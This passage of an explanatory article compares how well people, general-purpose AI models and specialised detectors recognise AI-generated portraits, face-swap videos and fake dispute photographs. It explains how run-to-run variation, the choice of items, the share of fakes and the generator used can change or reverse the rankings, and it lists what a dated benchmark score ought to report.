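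The best models overtook the average young adult, but probably not the best young adults. Scores among people in their twenties had a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Luck on a 20-item test would produce a standard deviation of about seven points on its own. Since variances add, rather than standard deviations, real ability also has a standard deviation of about seven points. Someone one standard deviation above average in ability would therefore be right about 95% of the time.

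A model's score also varied with the practice portraits. GPT-5.6-sol fell to 84.5% with one set, and GPT-5.4 ranged from 64.0% to 82.2%. Some of this variation had other causes. When the researchers repeated identical requests about two weeks later, GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 1.5%. A score from one run could therefore rank some models several places too high or too low.

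Each model also had to give a one-sentence reason for its answer, and these reasons tended to match the verdict whether or not it was correct. On AI portraits, answers that mentioned overly smooth skin were right 24 percentage points more often than average, but on real photographs, such answers were right 78 points less often. The models evidently described skin as too smooth when they had answered "AI". A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is correct, although "AI" verdicts that mentioned smoothness were right 12 points more often than those that didn't.

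The researchers made the fakes with two generators in July 2025. People started judging them a month later, and the models judged them about a year later. By then, the models could have trained on similar images, or even on these portraits and their exposed labels. The benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the models would beat people on portraits from a generator released in July 2026, or how they would do on other kinds of pictures.

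### Two hundred people and 95 detectors

People detected deepfakes better than machines did in a video experiment from March 2026. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, asked 100 volunteers to film themselves at home doing everyday things, such as drinking from a mug or walking around a room. This produced 500 videos, and the researchers used a free face-swapping program to make a fake from each one. They also took 1,000 videos from DF40, an established test set in which people mostly face the camera. A separate group of 100 people judged each collection, and each person judged 60 videos.

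| Videos | Average person | Average detector | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF40 | 74.3% | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| Phone videos | 78.4% | 53.7% | 63.1% |

The researchers made the 95 detectors by training 32 designs separately on each of three collections, though they had to leave out one combination. Many of the detectors performed poorly even on DF40, which lowered the average. A buyer would choose one of the better ones, and the 16 best were more accurate on DF40 than the average person. Nearly all of those 16 had been trained on other DF40 videos.

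On the phone videos, however, even the best detector scored about 15 points below the average person. A different threshold would not have closed the gap, because the highest detector AUC was 0.753, compared with 0.846 for people. The detectors may have done worse partly because they had trouble finding faces. In a related analysis of picture quality, software found no face in 221 of the 1,000 phone videos. People could also watch the whole scene, whereas detectors of this kind mostly examine a cropped face.

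This result is compatible with the portrait benchmark. The machines were specialised detectors rather than general-purpose AI models, and they judged moving faces in uneven light. The fakes were all face swaps, and Postiglione and colleagues included an older, lower-quality swapping model to get a range of flaws. Nobody has given GPT-5.6-sol and these detectors the same phone videos, so the two studies can't show which kind of machine is better.

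The comparison also depends on whether a "human judge" means one person or several. Each video had about six human ratings, and a weighted average of them was right 92.8% of the time on the phone videos. Combining all 95 detectors the same way gave 60.7%. On DF40, the two combined scores were much closer, at 89.0% for people and 86.9% for detectors.

### How the choice of items reverses the ranking

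The detector that did best on DF40, called FFD, was right only 52.0% of the time on the phone videos. It beat the average person by 19.1 points on DF40 and lost by 26.4 points on the phone videos. If a test takes a share w of its videos from DF40 and the rest from the phone collection, then

FFD's lead = 19.1w − 26.4(1 − w)

FFD's lead is zero when about 58% of the videos come from DF40. At 70%, FFD would lead by about five points, and at 40% it would trail by about eight. A test builder could therefore get either result with the same judges and videos by changing only how much weight each source gets. Adversarial filtering, which selects items that one side gets wrong, would skew the result even further.

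Scores also depend on which generator made the fakes. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people and four AI models on photographs like those people submit in consumer and insurance disputes. The researchers collected 200 real pictures of things like dented cars, spoiled food and torn clothes, and had six generators from late 2025 and early 2026 recreate each one. The models never labelled a real photograph fake, while people did so 35.8% of the time. The table gives accuracy for four of the generators, with real photographs and fakes weighted equally.

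| Fakes from | People | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 79% | 99% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 63% | 70% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 58% | 57% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 56% | 53% |

The models outscored people by 20 points on the easiest fakes but had no lead on the hardest. People scored slightly higher in the last two rows, by margins small enough to be chance, but a test built from those two generators would give no reason to prefer the models.

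The share of fakes can also reverse the ranking of people and models. People judged 64.8% of their images correctly, and the four models judged 41.9% to 63.8% of theirs correctly. But half of the images people saw were fake, compared with six-sevenths of those the models saw. The larger share of fakes lowered the models' scores because they were more likely to mistake a fake for a real image than the reverse. When real and fake images are weighted equally, the models score between 66.1% and 78.9%, and all four beat people.

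One of these models, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also tested on the portrait benchmark, where it tied for the highest score in June with 87.1%. That score was a poor guide to its performance on the dispute photographs, where it scored 66.2% with equal weighting and detected only 1% of the fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Tan and colleagues gave it no labelled examples, and the subjects and generators were different too, so any of these could explain the drop.

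### What to report with a dated score

A score needs enough detail for someone to tell later which fakes and judges it describes. The portrait benchmark provides most of what is needed:

| What to report | In the portrait benchmark |
|---|---|
| Generators and versions | ChatGPT-4o's image generator and Imagen 3, used in July 2025 |
| Item selection | 66 portraits from a public Flickr collection and two AI recreations of each |
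| Judges | 19 named models, each shown four labelled examples; 1,667 volunteers aged 20 to 69 |
| Dates of judging | Models in June and July 2026; people from August 2025 to early 2026 |
| Share of fakes | Two-thirds for models and half for people, with the models' scores reweighted to half |
| Sensitivity and criterion | For GPT-5.6-sol, d' = 3.13 and c = +0.44 |

The record should list the date of judging separately from the date the fakes were made, because the gap between them shows how much time judges had to become familiar with the generator. When the judge is an AI model, the record should also include the exact prompt and the range of scores over several runs. If the test has earlier versions, the record should give results on the anchor items, with real and fake items reported separately.

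Alongside d' and c, builders should publish the false-alarm rate and the hit rate for each generator, so that readers can reweight them. Readers can also use the raw rates to tell when d' is unreliable. Qwen3-VL had no false alarms on the 200 dispute photographs, so its d' can't be calculated without a correction for the zero rate. The usual correction gives a d' of about 2.35, which would imply an AUC of 0.95 if the two underlying distributions were normal and equally wide. But Tan and colleagues calculated an AUC of only 0.61 from the model's answers and confidence ratings, below the 0.69 for people.
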